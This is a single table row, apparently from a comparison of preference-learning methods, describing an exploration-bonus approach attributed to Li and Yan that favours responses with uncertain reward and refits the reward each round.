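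| Exploration bonus (Li and Yan) | Responses whose reward is uncertain | A new reward fit and a new comparison every round | Near: recent policies, with a push towards uncertain responses | Proofs for a short list of responses |
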